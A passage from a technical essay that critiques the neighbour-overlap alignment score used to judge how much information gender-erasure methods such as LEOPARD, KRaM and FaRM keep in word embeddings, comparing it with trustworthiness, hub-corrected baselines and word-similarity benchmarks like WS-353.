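Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues chose $k = n/2$ because the score then correlated best with task accuracy on synthetic data. They warn that a very small $k$ may give many erasers low scores, while a $k$ close to $n$ gives almost every eraser a score near 1. Saillenfest and Lemberger use the same $k$ and interpret the score as a measure of local geometry.

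A neighbourhood containing half the data isn't local in any ordinary sense. On the gendered GloVe words, setting $k = n/2$ only separates the nearer half of the list from the farther half. Koepke and colleagues consider even 1% of the data a coarse neighbourhood. Here, 1% would be 150 words, one fiftieth of the number used.

Suppose 15,000 words form ten well-separated clusters of 1,500, perhaps one for each broad topic. One eraser shuffles the words within each cluster but leaves the clusters in place. Another shuffles the positions of the clusters but leaves the arrangement of words within each one unchanged. The table gives the rescaled scores for both erasers.

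| $k$ | Words shuffled within clusters | Clusters shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| 7,500 | 1.00 | 0.11 |

The within-cluster shuffle ruins the vectors for looking up similar words, while shuffling the clusters does no harm. A single score at $k = n/2$ would lead to the opposite conclusion. The 0.11 for shuffled clusters corresponds to an unscaled score of 0.56, about the same as CLUB's. An eraser could therefore match CLUB's score while preserving every word's 1,499 nearest neighbours, so the score doesn't show that CLUB destroyed the finer structure.

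Papers should report the rescaled score for a range of neighbourhood sizes, for example from 10 words up to half the data. Researchers who evaluate methods for drawing high-dimensional data already plot such curves, usually on a logarithmic scale so that small neighbourhoods are visible. The curve can also be reduced to one number. *Perplexity-free Parametric t-SNE* uses a weighted average of the rescaled scores, with weight $1/k$ for each size:

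$$\text{AUC} = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n-2} \tilde A_k/k}{\sum_{k=1}^{n-2} 1/k}.$$

For 15,000 words, neighbourhood sizes up to 100 get 51% of the total weight, and sizes of 7,500 or more get 7%. An unweighted average can emphasise larger sizes instead. *AutoManifold* (2026) averages two other neighbourhood measures over sizes from 5 to 200 without such weights, and notes that sizes of 100 and above account for about 64% of the result.

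### How far the neighbours moved

The alignment score counts a new neighbour the same whether it was previously just outside the list or among the most distant items in the vocabulary. Two older measures, trustworthiness and continuity, take this difference into account. Venna and Kaski, in *Local multidimensional scaling*, use them to judge two-dimensional pictures of data, but they apply equally well to erased vectors.

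Trustworthiness penalises new neighbours according to how far away they used to be. Let $U_k(i)$ be the set of words that are among word $i$'s $k$ nearest neighbours only after erasure, and let $r(i,j)$ be word $j$'s original place in the list of words ordered by distance from $i$. Then

$$T_k = 1 - \frac{2}{nk(2n-3k-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in U_k(i)}\big(r(i,j)-k\big).$$

Continuity uses the same formula for the neighbours that a word has lost, with their places after erasure.

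In the six-word example, "queen" moves from fourth place to second on the list for "uncle". With $k = 2$, the penalty is $4 - 2 = 2$. The penalties for new neighbours add up to 7 and the factor in front of the sum is $1/30$, so trustworthiness is $1 - 7/30 \approx 0.77$. The penalties for lost neighbours add up to 6, so continuity is 0.80. Most of the new neighbours had already ranked close to the top two.

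Because both neighbour lists have the same length, a new neighbour replaces each one lost. The alignment score therefore can't distinguish an eraser that brings unrelated words together from one that drives related words apart, but trustworthiness and continuity can.

Chen and Buja also report the overlap separately for each point, to find the parts of a picture that misrepresent the data. An erasure paper could do the same to list the words that lost the most neighbours. If these were mostly words such as "uncle" and "aunt", the change would be easier to accept than if they were names of diseases or professions.

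Outside visualisation, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues cite Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), who used a similar measure to study the stability of word embeddings. There, a word's neighbours change because of how the vectors were made, not because anyone is trying to erase something.

*How much does the map of science depend on the embedding model?* (Treny Ortega, 2026) compares ten text models on 500,000 scientific publications. Within the same discipline and five-year period, two models shared on average eight of the 25 papers nearest to a given paper, an overlap of 0.32. Two models that both work well can thus give a paper mostly different nearest neighbours, so an erased set of vectors with an overlap of 0.32 at $k = 25$ isn't necessarily poor.

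### Hubs and better baselines

In high dimensions, the distances from a point to all the others tend to become nearly equal. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) describes two consequences. A little noise can change which points are nearest, so overlap at small $k$ may fall even when the vectors have barely changed. And points slightly closer to the centre of the data can become hubs, which are among the nearest neighbours of very many other points.

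Hubs are common in practice. *GICDM* (2026) examines the vectors that several image models produce. Even in the least affected case, the 1% of images that appeared most often in lists of five nearest neighbours did so more than four times as often as the average image, and 10% of images appeared in none.

If the same words are popular before and after erasure, the lists overlap even when they have nothing else in common. Suppose half of the words are central and appear in 80% of all neighbour lists, while the other half appear in only 20%. Every list then contains half the data on average, as it should at $k = n/2$. If the lists are otherwise unrelated, a central word appears in both of a given word's lists with probability $0.8^2$, and any other word with probability $0.2^2$. The expected score is

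$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68.$$

This exceeds KRaM's 0.65, even though the erased vectors preserve only how central each word is and nothing about which words are related.

The usual simulated baseline doesn't correct for this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, randomly reassign one set of vectors to the inputs, recompute the similarity score, and repeat this many times. They use a high percentile of the resulting scores, typically the 95th, as a threshold and rescale the real score so that anything at or below the threshold becomes 0. But reassigning the vectors also reassigns their popularity, so central words no longer match central words, and the simulated scores average about 0.50.

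The method is still useful for other purposes. Gröger and colleagues show that the chance level of neighbour overlap doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, whereas many other similarity measures give unrelated vectors higher scores as dimensions are added. This makes it fairer to compare KCE's 100-dimensional output with FaRM's 247-dimensional output. They also show that if a paper reports only the highest of many scores, the simulation must also select the highest score. The same applies to reporting the best alignment score from several training runs.

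To account for hubs, we can leave every vector with its own word, compare one word's neighbours before erasure with another word's neighbours after erasure, and average over many such pairs. Hubs still produce matches, but any link between a particular word and its own neighbours is lost. In the example, this baseline is 0.68 instead of 0.50, so a score of 0.68 would be no better than chance.

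## Word-similarity benchmarks as a second check

The alignment score compares erased vectors only with the originals, so it counts every change in the neighbours as a loss, even an improvement. Word vectors can also be checked against human ratings of how close two words are in meaning. If the ranking of word pairs by vector similarity matches the human ranking about as well after erasure as before, much of the meaning has probably survived.

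Erasure papers mostly use WordSim-353 (WS-353), a list of 353 English word pairs. *The WordSimilarity-353 Test Collection* (Gabrilovich, 2002) reports that 13 people rated 153 of the pairs on a scale from 0 to 10, and another group of 16 rated the remaining 200 on the same scale. The benchmark uses each pair's average rating.

### From ratings to a score

Faruqui, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2016), in *Problems With Evaluation of Word Embeddings Using Word Similarity Tasks*, describe the standard procedure:

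1. Take every rated pair for which both words have a vector.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of the two vectors, $\frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$.
3. Rank the pairs once by human rating and once by cosine similarity.
4. Report Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. It is 1 if they agree completely, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

For $m$ pairs without ties, Spearman's correlation is

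$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)},$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of pair $i$.

The ratings in this example come from WS-353, but the vectors are invented. Let "lad" be $(2, 1, 2)$ and "brother" $(2, -1, 2)$, with gender as the third number. Their cosine similarity is $7/9 \approx 0.78$. If an eraser deletes the third number, the similarity falls to $3/5 = 0.60$. The words in the other three pairs have no gender component, so their similarities don't change.

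| Pair | Human rating | Cosine before (rank) | Cosine after (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| money, cash | 9.15 | 0.90 (1) | 0.90 (1) |
| lad, brother | 4.46 | 0.78 (2) | 0.60 (3) |
| development, issue | 3.97 | 0.65 (3) | 0.65 (2) |
| stock, jaguar | 0.92 | 0.10 (4) | 0.10 (4) |

Before erasure the rankings agree and $\rho = 1$. Afterwards two word pairs have swapped places, each with a rank difference of 1, so $\rho = 1 - 12/60 = 0.8$. "Lad" and "brother" were similar partly because both are male, so removing gender as intended lowered the score.

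### What the ratings measure

The human ratings are a debatable standard. Gabrilovich's raters were told to judge how *related* two words were, not how similar they were. Faruqui and colleagues point out that "cup" and "coffee" have a higher score in WS-353 than "car" and "train", although a cup and coffee are not similar.

SimLex-999 (Hill, Reichart and Korhonen, 2014) is a list of 999 word pairs rated for similarity alone. It covers adjectives and verbs as well as nouns. The Cambridge Computer Laboratory compares two of its pairs with their ratings in another list, WS-353. "Coast" and "shore" score about 9 on both lists, but "clothes" and "closet" score 8.00 in WS-353 and 1.96 in SimLex-999.

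*A Study on Similarity and Relatedness Using Distributional and WordNet-based Approaches* (Agirre, Alfonseca and colleagues, 2009) divided WS-353 into a similarity set of 203 pairs and a relatedness set of 252, with unrelated pairs included in both. One of the paper's methods, based on the exact words surrounding a term, scored 0.77 on similarity and 0.46 on relatedness. A simpler method that ignored word order scored 0.70 and 0.62. Which method is better depends on the kind of closeness we want, and the same is true when comparing two erasers.

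Raters also disagree. *Semantic Similarity from Natural Language and Ontology Analysis* (2017) reports a correlation of 0.67 between participants for SimLex-999, with about 50 people rating each pair. WS-353 has far fewer raters. If individual ratings of a pair typically varied by 2 points, the average of 13 ratings would have a standard error of about 0.55. That is more than the 0.49 separating "lad, brother" from "development, issue", so the swap in the example might not be a mistake. Agirre and colleagues defend the older lists by citing studies in which human scores correlated very highly with each other.

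*Measuring semantic similarity by Word INterchangeability* (Kliegr and Zamazal, 2018) provides new ratings of the WS-353 pairs, one set collected under the original guidelines and others under different ones. Scoring the same erased vectors against each set would show whether the ranking of erasers changes with the instructions given to the raters.

### Do the scores agree with neighbour overlap?

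Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report both measures for five erased versions of GloVe, and describe them as "relatively well correlated".

| Vectors | $A_k$ at $k = n/2$ | WS-353 |
|---|---|---|
| Original GloVe | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| KRaM | 0.65 | 0.48 |
| InfoNCE | 0.55 | 0.19 |
| KNIFE | 0.53 | 0.10 |
| CLUB | 0.55 | 0.06 |
| MINE | 0.54 | 0.03 |

The Pearson correlation between the two columns is 0.95 over the five erased versions, but 0.28 without KRaM. The alignment scores of the other four erasers differ by at most 0.02, so their order could easily change with another training run, and neither correlation is good evidence of whether the two measures agree. The table supports only a cruder claim, that the four erasers that left the neighbours almost random also did badly on human ratings, while KRaM did better on both measures.

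The WS-353 scores add information about those four. Vectors unrelated to the ratings score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{m-1}$ for $m$ pairs. About 95% of such scores fall within 0.10 of zero with all 353 pairs, and within 0.14 with 200 pairs. KNIFE, CLUB and MINE are therefore indistinguishable from random vectors on this test. This narrows down what went wrong with CLUB. Its alignment score alone was compatible with an eraser that only moved broad topics around, but such an eraser would keep "money" near "cash" and should score well above CLUB's 0.06.

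Saillenfest and Lemberger's results are less clear-cut. The standard version of LEOPARD in their main comparison keeps 75 dimensions, while the cascaded version, which first makes the group averages equal, keeps 125.

| Eraser | $A_k$ at $k = n/2$ | WS-353 |
|---|---|---|
| FaRM | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| KRaM | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| LEOPARD, standard | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| LEOPARD, cascaded | 0.76 | 0.64 |

Here the correlation is −0.16. The two versions of LEOPARD have almost the same overlap but differ by 0.19 on WS-353, and KRaM has the lowest overlap but beats standard LEOPARD by 0.13.

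This result also depends on one method. If we replace its standard 75-dimensional version with the 200-dimensional version from the same paper, which has scores of 0.83 and 0.65, the correlation rises to 0.93. The 200-dimensional version erases much less, since a probe still predicts gender with 77.5% accuracy. With only four or five erasers, the correlation mostly reflects which ones the authors chose to list.

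The supplement to the LEOPARD paper has enough data for a better test because it covers 27 erased versions of GloVe. Eleven come from standard LEOPARD and eleven from cascaded LEOPARD, and these keep between 25 and 275 dimensions.

| Versions compared | Number | Correlation between $A_k$ and WS-353 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard LEOPARD | 11 | 0.99 |
| Cascaded LEOPARD | 11 | 0.90 |
| All erased versions | 27 | 0.59 |

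Within one method, the measures fall together as the eraser deletes more dimensions, but they are much less closely related across methods. At an alignment score of 0.78, standard LEOPARD scores 0.48 on WS-353 and cascaded LEOPARD scores 0.64. So overlap seems a reasonable guide to how many dimensions a given eraser should delete, but a poor one for choosing between erasers if we care about similarity judgements.

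### Why they come apart

The alignment score at $k = n/2$ depends only on which words fall in the nearer half of the dataset, and a few directions with large variance can largely determine that. WS-353 requires finer information to rank "money, cash" above "lad, brother", and this information probably lies in many directions with small variance. When standard LEOPARD keeps only 25 of GloVe's 300 dimensions, its alignment score is still 0.68, but its WS-353 score falls to 0.24.

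The alignment score and WS-353 also use different words. Saillenfest and Lemberger's GloVe dataset consists of 21,996 gendered and neutral words, while the WS-353 pairs are mostly ordinary nouns, many of them probably outside that set. A nonlinear eraser could preserve the embeddings of the words it was trained on and distort the rest, or the reverse. Computing the alignment score on the WS-353 words as well would separate this effect from the first one.

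KRaM's rescaling of vector lengths may also help explain why it ranks last on overlap but second on WS-353 in the LEOPARD comparison. If the alignment score used Euclidean distance, the rescaling would have lowered KRaM's overlap somewhat without affecting its WS-353 score, because cosine similarity ignores length.

WS-353 scores also depend on implementation and training details. KRaM scores 0.48 in its own paper and 0.58 in Saillenfest and Lemberger's version, whose alignment score is slightly lower. The cascaded version of LEOPARD with 150 dimensions has an alignment score of 0.78 whether it trains on the full dataset at once or in batches of 512 words. With the small batches, its WS-353 score rises from 0.64 to 0.69, but gender accuracy also rises, from 55.9% to 65.7%. A WS-353 comparison between erasers should therefore use versions that remove about the same amount of gender.

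The number of pairs is also small. Saillenfest and Lemberger used 196, which they describe as the pairs with human ratings and both words among GloVe's 150,000 most common. Most words in WS-353 are common, so it would be odd for so many pairs to fail that condition. I suspect they started from the 203 pairs of the similarity set. Both erasure papers cite Agirre and colleagues for the benchmark and report 0.70 for the original vectors. That is closer to the 0.695 Ravfogel and colleagues got for GloVe on the similarity set than to their 0.599 on the relatedness set. If my suspicion is right, the published "WS-353" scores are little evidence of whether relatedness survived.

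With 196 pairs, a score of 0.64 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.72. Comparing two erasers is somewhat easier because both are scored on the same pairs, and a suitable test accounts for how similarly they rank them. Faruqui and colleagues recommend Steiger's test for this and complain that papers consistently omit such tests. The gap between 0.45 and 0.64 would be significant even if the two erasers' cosine similarities had a correlation of only 0.3. The gap between FaRM's 0.57 and cascaded LEOPARD's 0.64 would be significant if that correlation were 0.9, but not if it were 0.7, and Saillenfest and Lemberger don't report it.

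### When erasure raises the score

After 35 rounds of INLP, GloVe embeddings scored higher on every similarity test that Ravfogel and colleagues tried. One of these, MTurk-771, consists of 771 word pairs rated for relatedness.

| Test | Before INLP | After INLP |
|---|---|---|
| WS-353, similarity set | 0.695 | 0.799 |
| WS-353, relatedness set | 0.599 | 0.698 |
| SimLex-999 | 0.373 | 0.489 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.684 | 0.728 |

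Ravfogel and colleagues call the improvement surprising because INLP only removes information. They suggest that many words have a large gender component that has little to do with how people judge similarity, but they don't test this explanation.

For example, if "king" is $(2, 1, 2)$ and "queen" is $(2, 1, -2)$, with gender again in third place, their cosine similarity is only $1/9$. Deleting the gender component raises it to 1, which is closer to what a human rater would say. The two vectors already shared the information about royalty, but their opposite gender components cancelled most of its contribution to the similarity.

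Word frequency may also have contributed. Faruqui and colleagues describe evidence that words of similar frequency end up closer together than their meanings justify. INLP's classifiers had to separate gendered words from neutral ones, and the words with the largest gender components necessarily have fairly long vectors. Some of the deleted directions may therefore have correlated with length or frequency more than with gender. Deleting the same number of directions that predict frequency, and then the same number of random ones, would help distinguish the two explanations.

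A word-similarity score measures how well the cosine similarity between word vectors matches human ratings, not how much information the vectors retain. The score can rise while information disappears, as with INLP. It can also fall without any loss of information if an eraser only stretches the vectors along some directions, because anyone who knows how they were stretched can undo it.

A good score also doesn't measure changes to words missing from the list. Ravfogel and colleagues list nearest neighbours before and after INLP. The neighbours of an ordinary noun such as "couch" barely change in meaning, going from "sofa", "sitting" and "bed" to "sofa", "couches" and "loveseat". For "john", they change from "james", "william" and "paul" to "deere", "scatman" and "betjeman". INLP was supposed to make the vector for "john" less male, but it also seems to have moved the word from among first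 names to among famous Johns, a change WS-353 could hardly detect.

Faruqui and colleagues also cite studies that found no strong correlation between word-similarity scores and performance on text classification, parsing or sentiment analysis. They recommend testing word vectors on the intended task. When that task is unknown, the best compromise is probably to use several control concepts and more than one similarity list.

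### Sentences and language models

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues note that WS-353 needs human annotation, which may not be feasible for anything other than word vectors. This is partly because a language model gives the same word a different vector in each sentence. WS-353 rates "bank" and "money" 8.5 out of 10, which fits a financial bank but not a river bank. Faruqui and colleagues describe a dataset that avoids this problem by having people rate two words in given contexts, which suits language-model vectors better than a list of word pairs without context.

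The four-step procedure also works unchanged on lists of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. *Just Rank* (2022) argues that these lists share the main faults of the word lists, including a vague definition of similarity and little direct relevance to later tasks. It proposes EvalRank, which uses only highly similar pairs and checks how high each item's partner ranks among a large set of candidates. In experiments with more than 60 models, EvalRank results matched performance on ten later tasks better than similarity ratings did. An erasure study could run EvalRank before and after erasure, using sentences with known paraphrases instead of graded ratings.

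When the data has a second label, using it as a control concept is a more direct check. In Saillenfest and Lemberger's tests on BERT vectors from Bias in Bios, profession accuracy was 80.0% before erasure. After KRaM, gender accuracy was 56.4% and profession accuracy was 51.4%. Cascaded LEOPARD with 150 dimensions gave about the same gender accuracy, 55.9%, but kept profession accuracy at 65.5%.

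Without labels or ratings, researchers could use similarities between the original vectors in place of human ratings. They would compute cosine similarities for the same few thousand word pairs before and after erasure and report Spearman's correlation between the two lists. The sample should include many close pairs, because nearly all pairs in a random sample are unrelated and the result would mostly reflect broad geometry, much like the alignment score at $k = n/2$. This check would count INLP's improvement as damage because it has no outside standard.

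If concept labels are available, it would help to compute the correlation separately for pairs that share a label and pairs that don't. Removing gender should bring "king" and "queen" closer relative to "king" and "uncle", which lowers the correlation over all pairs. This shift has little effect within each group, so a low correlation there is better evidence that the eraser has disturbed something other than gender.

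## When neighbour overlap tracks retained information

Human similarity ratings exist for few kinds of data, so the alignment score is often the only measure of retention. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues support it with two synthetic experiments where they controlled how much information was retained. The score correlated strongly with the amount retained in both experiments, but this is weaker evidence than it appears.

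### The simulated erasure

The first experiment removes information from random vectors a little at a time:

1. Draw a set of vectors of 100 numbers each from a uniform distribution.
2. Label each vector with a random linear rule, by multiplying its numbers by random weights, adding up the results and taking the sign.
3. Find the principal directions of the data, ordered from the largest variance to the smallest.
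4. Delete the directions one at a time. After each deletion, record how accurately a classifier predicts the labels from the reduced vectors, and compute $A_k$ between the original and reduced vectors.
5. Compute the Pearson correlation between the accuracies and the alignment scores.

The label stands for information an eraser should keep. There is no concept to erase, and the deletions don't depend on the labels.

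Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues compared $A_k$ with other measures, including the Kraskov-Stögbauer-Grassberger (KSG) estimator of mutual information. For each point, KSG takes the distance to the $k$-th nearest neighbour in the combined space of $x$ and $z$, then counts the points within that distance in $x$ alone and in $z$ alone. Lower counts give a higher estimate of mutual information. Three simpler measures count how many neighbour lists each point appears in and compare these counts before and after erasure.

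| Measure | Correlation in the simulated erasure | Correlation in the Gaussian experiment |
|---|---|---|
| $A_k$ at $k = n/2$ | 0.994 | 0.969 |
| KSG estimator | 0.965 | 0.989 |
| List counts, L1 distance | 0.905 | 0.564 |
| List counts, KL divergence | 0.874 | 0.490 |
| List counts, L2 distance | 0.865 | 0.458 |

### Why the correlation is nearly built in

Accuracy and $A_k$ both fall as directions are removed, and at $k = n/2$ they should follow almost the same curve. Suppose the data is centred on zero with equal variance in every direction, and let $s$ be the share of directions that remain.

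A label is the sign of a weighted sum over all 100 directions. After some deletions, a classifier can use only the part of the sum that remains, which has a correlation of about $\sqrt{s}$ with the full sum. Two normally distributed quantities centred on zero with correlation $\rho$ have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12 + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, so the best accuracy is about

$$\frac12 + \frac{\arcsin\sqrt{s}}{\pi}.$$

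The squared distance between two vectors is also a sum over directions. At $k = n/2$, a vector is a neighbour if its distance is below the median. The distance after deletion again correlates at about $\sqrt{s}$ with the original distance, and the share of neighbours kept follows the same formula. With 90, 50 and 10 directions left, accuracy and $A_k$ should both be about 0.90, 0.75 and 0.60.

In this idealised version, the number of remaining directions is a much cruder measure that uses no information about neighbours, yet its correlation with accuracy is 0.995. A correlation of 0.994 therefore can't show that neighbour overlap is a good measure of retention.

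The formula also suggests why $k = n/2$ gave the highest correlation. The random rule splits the data into two roughly equal classes, and $k = n/2$ splits each word's list of distances in half, so the overlap and accuracy curves match. With a neighbourhood of 1% of the data and half of the directions left, $A_k$ would be about 0.27 while accuracy was still 75%. Although $k = n/2$ is now the standard choice, its match with the equal class split in this simulated task is no reason to prefer it for other tasks.

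Pearson correlation measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, and mutual information need not be a linear function of accuracy, so the lower correlation for KSG does not mean that it tracks information less well. Under a rank correlation, any measure that fell at every step would score a perfect 1 whenever accuracy also fell at every step.

### Orthogonal projection does not preserve neighbours

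Deleting directions in this way is an orthogonal projection, the type of eraser that LEOPARD uses. Saillenfest and Lemberger write that orthogonality ensures "strict preservation of the local structure", and describe pairwise distances as preserved. This is true only of pairs that don't differ in the deleted directions. For a projection $P$, Pythagoras' theorem gives

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|Px-Py\|^2 + \|(I-P)(x-y)\|^2.$$

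The last term is the part of the squared distance that lies in the deleted directions. It varies from pair to pair, so the order of a word's neighbours can change. In the six-word example, deleting the gender number was also an orthogonal projection, and it left only 7 of 12 neighbours in place.

Saillenfest and Lemberger's own GloVe results at $k = n/2$ also contradict strict preservation. The table compares some of them with the values the formula gives for data that varies equally in all 300 directions.

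| Eraser | Directions kept | $A_k$ from the formula | Reported $A_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 298 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Standard LEOPARD | 275 | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Standard LEOPARD | 150 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Standard LEOPARD | 25 | 0.59 | 0.68 |

The formula comes fairly close, even though GloVe vectors don't vary equally in all directions. Light erasure reduces overlap more than the formula predicts, probably because most of these words were chosen for their large gender components, so the deleted gender directions contribute more than average to the distances between them. Heavy erasure reduces overlap less than predicted, which suggests that the 25 directions LEOPARD keeps also contribute more than average.

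Orthogonal projection has a weaker advantage. It never increases the distance between two points, and it doesn't stretch or bend the directions it keeps. A neural network can increase distances and stretch or bend directions, so two erasers that remove the same amount of information can have very different alignment scores.

### Comparing erasers with equal leakage

A harder test would compare different erasers at the same probe accuracy. If $A_k$ measures retention, then among erasers that leave a gender probe at, say, 54% accuracy, those with higher $A_k$ should keep more of a control concept such as profession. With probe accuracy fixed, differences in erasure strength alone could not produce the correlation.

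The supplement to the LEOPARD paper allows a small version of this test on GloVe, using WS-353 scores to measure retained meaning. "FaRM after LEACE" means that LEACE made the group averages equal before FaRM was applied.

| Eraser | Gender accuracy | $A_k$ at $k = n/2$ | WS-353 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard LEOPARD, 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| FaRM after LEACE | 54.0% | 0.66 | 0.56 |
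| KRaM | 53.7% | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The two measures rank these erasers in opposite orders, but cascaded LEOPARD doesn't fit this pattern. Its versions with 150 and 125 dimensions have gender accuracies of 55.9% and 51.8%, so a version in between would have about 54% and would score about 0.77 on overlap and 0.64 on WS-353, the best result on both. With that version included, the correlation between the measures is close to zero. Four erasers are too few to rule out a relationship, but these results give no reason to choose an eraser by its $A_k$ once leakage is equal.

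Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues also report $A_k$ alongside performance on a real task. They use the UCI Crimes dataset, which covers 1,994 US communities. The concept to erase is the African-American share of the population, and the task is to predict violent crime per capita. The table gives mean squared errors, so a higher error on the concept means better removal and a lower error on crime means better retention.

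| Eraser | Error on concept | Error on crime | $A_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.046 | 1.00 |
| INLP | 0.056 | 0.055 | 0.90 |
| R-LACE | 0.022 | 0.038 | 0.81 |
| KRaM, linear version | 0.082 | 0.067 | 0.69 |
| FaRM | 0.064 | 0.050 | 0.62 |
| KRaM | 0.104 | 0.069 | 0.59 |
| Random vectors | 0.251 | 0.211 | 0.50 |

INLP and FaRM remove similar amounts of the concept. Although INLP keeps far more neighbours, FaRM predicts crime slightly better. FaRM's 0.005 advantage could easily be noise, since R-LACE beats the original vectors by 0.008 even though a projection can't add information. Across the five erasers, higher overlap correlates only moderately with lower crime error (−0.48). Adding the random vectors would make the relationship look much stronger, because they do badly on both measures.

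The erasers that Simai and colleagues compared on Bias in Bios would provide a better test. At about 56% gender accuracy, they differed by up to 18 points in profession accuracy. Computing $A_k$ for the erased vectors would show whether the score predicts that difference.

The benchmark *ReSi* (2024) provides another template. Across all pairs of models in a set, it correlates the similarity of their representations with the difference in their accuracy and with how much their predictions differ. According to *From Layers to Networks* (2026), the models in each set share an architecture and training data and differ only in random seed. A similar study could train one eraser with many seeds, keep the runs with equal leakage, and check whether those with lower $A_k$ changed more of a profession classifier's predictions.

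### Correlated Gaussians

In their second experiment, Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues drew two sets of normally distributed samples with a known correlation $\sigma$. The mutual information then has an exact formula:

$$I(X;Z) = -\tfrac12 \log(1-\sigma^2).$$

They compared each measure with this value. KSG had the highest correlation, 0.989, followed by $A_k$ with 0.969. They attribute the lower result for $A_k$ to the lack of a one-to-one mapping between the two sets.

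$A_k$ compares the neighbours of $x_i$ with those of $z_i$, so each $x_i$ had to be paired with a $z_i$. Without this pairing, the score would have stayed near the random floor whatever the value of $\sigma$. But $x$ did not determine $z$, because each $z_i$ also contains independent noise.

Part of the difference may again come from the shape of the curves. Raising $\sigma$ from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the mutual information from 2.8 to 4.5 bits, and the mutual information grows without limit as $\sigma$ approaches 1. $A_k$ cannot exceed 1, so it can rise only slightly further. Even with perfect pairing and no sampling error, the relationship between the two measures would not be a straight line.

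Together, the two experiments support $A_k$ under fairly narrow conditions:

- Each erased vector is paired with its original.
- The eraser deletes directions or adds noise, and does not reshape the vectors in other ways.
- The information that matters is spread across the directions that dominate distances.
- The distance measure and the relative neighbourhood size $k/n$ stay the same in every comparison.

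LEOPARD meets the second condition, but KRaM, FaRM and Obliviator use neural networks that can reshape the vectors. Whether real data meets the third condition depends on the attribute. A broad topic probably affects many directions, while a rare but important distinction may affect only a few.

### Scrambling that loses nothing

Suppose each representation is a single number with four decimal places, from 0.0000 to 0.9999, and each of the 10,000 possible values occurs once. The "eraser" reverses the digits, so 0.1234 becomes 0.4321. Reversing them again restores the original, so all $\log_2 10{,}000 \approx 13.3$ bits survive.

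Reversing each number's digits changes its neighbours. Before the reversal, 0.1234 is next to 0.1233 and 0.1235. The reversal turns 0.1234 into 0.4321 and its neighbours into 0.3321 and 0.5321, which are far from it. Its new neighbours are 0.4320 and 0.4322, which used to be 0.0234 and 0.2234. At $k = 10$, no number keeps any of its neighbours, so $A_{10} = 0$. At $k = n/2$, the score is about 0.50, the same as for unrelated vectors, because a number's original leading digits determine its old neighbours and its original final digits determine its new ones.

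Some common probes would also fail here. Suppose the concept is whether the original number is at least 0.5. The reversed numbers have almost no linear correlation with the originals, so a linear probe would score close to 50%. A nearest-neighbour probe that used only the closest number would often be right, because the final digits of adjacent numbers usually fall in the same half of the range from 0 to 9. One that used a vote among several hundred neighbours would score close to chance, since the two classes are almost equally common among them. Yet the fourth decimal place of the reversed number still determines the concept exactly. Probe accuracy can therefore be at chance while $A_k$ is at its floor, even when the eraser has removed nothing.

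### Stretching one direction

Among the points $A = (0,0)$, $B = (1,0)$ and $C = (0,2)$, the nearest neighbour of $A$ is $B$. If we multiply the first coordinate by 10, $B$ moves to $(10,0)$ and the nearest neighbour of $A$ becomes $C$.

In principle, a linear probe can be just as accurate after this change. If the probe gave the first coordinate a weight of 5, it can now use a weight of 0.5 and produce the same output for every point. In practice the result may change a little, because training often penalises large weights or stops after a fixed number of steps.

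With 100 independent coordinates of equal variance, multiplying one of them by 100 makes it dominate all distances. The overlap $A_k$ at $k = n/2$ then falls to about 0.53, although every linear rule that worked before still has an exact equivalent.

The same problem occurs in real models. Hoy, Lutterbach and colleagues (2026), in *Native Geometry vs. Linear Recoverability*, used 16 image models to compare vectors for the same astronomical objects from two sky surveys. At $k = 10$, the average neighbour overlap between the surveys was 0.022, compared with 0.003 by chance. They then trained a linear map from one survey's vectors to the other's on 13,107 objects, which raised the overlap to 0.042 when tested on another 3,277.

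Rotation and uniform scaling leave neighbours unchanged, so they can't explain the increase. Hoy and colleagues found that most of it came from the learned maps stretching some directions much more than others. The surveys' vectors therefore had more in common than their raw neighbour overlap showed.

Erasure studies could use this method by fitting a linear map from $z$ back to $x$ on some of the words, applying it to the rest, and computing $A_k$ between the originals and the reconstructions. In the stretched example, the map would undo the stretching and the score would return to 1. If an eraser had deleted directions that could not be predicted from the others, no map could recover them. Reporting both scores for KRaM would help distinguish information it removed from information it moved or rescaled.

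### A feature too small to affect distances

Overlap can also stay high when important information disappears. For example, each of the 15,000 gendered words could have 100 independent coordinates with a standard deviation of 1, plus one more that is +0.01 for male-biased words and −0.01 for female-biased ones. A linear rule based on the sign of the last coordinate would then identify gender with 100% accuracy.

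The squared distance between two words averages about 200, and a difference in gender adds only $0.02^2 = 0.0004$. Deleting the gender coordinate would change one of the 7,500 nearest neighbours for roughly one word in forty and none for the others, so $A_k$ would still round to 1.000. It would also be 1 if we left the vectors untouched, so $A_k$ doesn't show whether gender is perfectly readable or completely gone.

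An ideal eraser could then remove gender with almost no loss of overlap. But the small coordinate could equally hold something worth keeping, such as whether a word names a medicine, and an eraser that deleted it by accident would still have an almost perfect alignment score.

Rescaling every direction to the same variance before computing $A_k$ would help in this example, because deleting the small coordinate would then lower the score to about 0.97. But in real vectors, many low-variance directions may hold mostly noise, and rescaling would give them as much influence as the other directions.

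### Does scrambled information count as retained?

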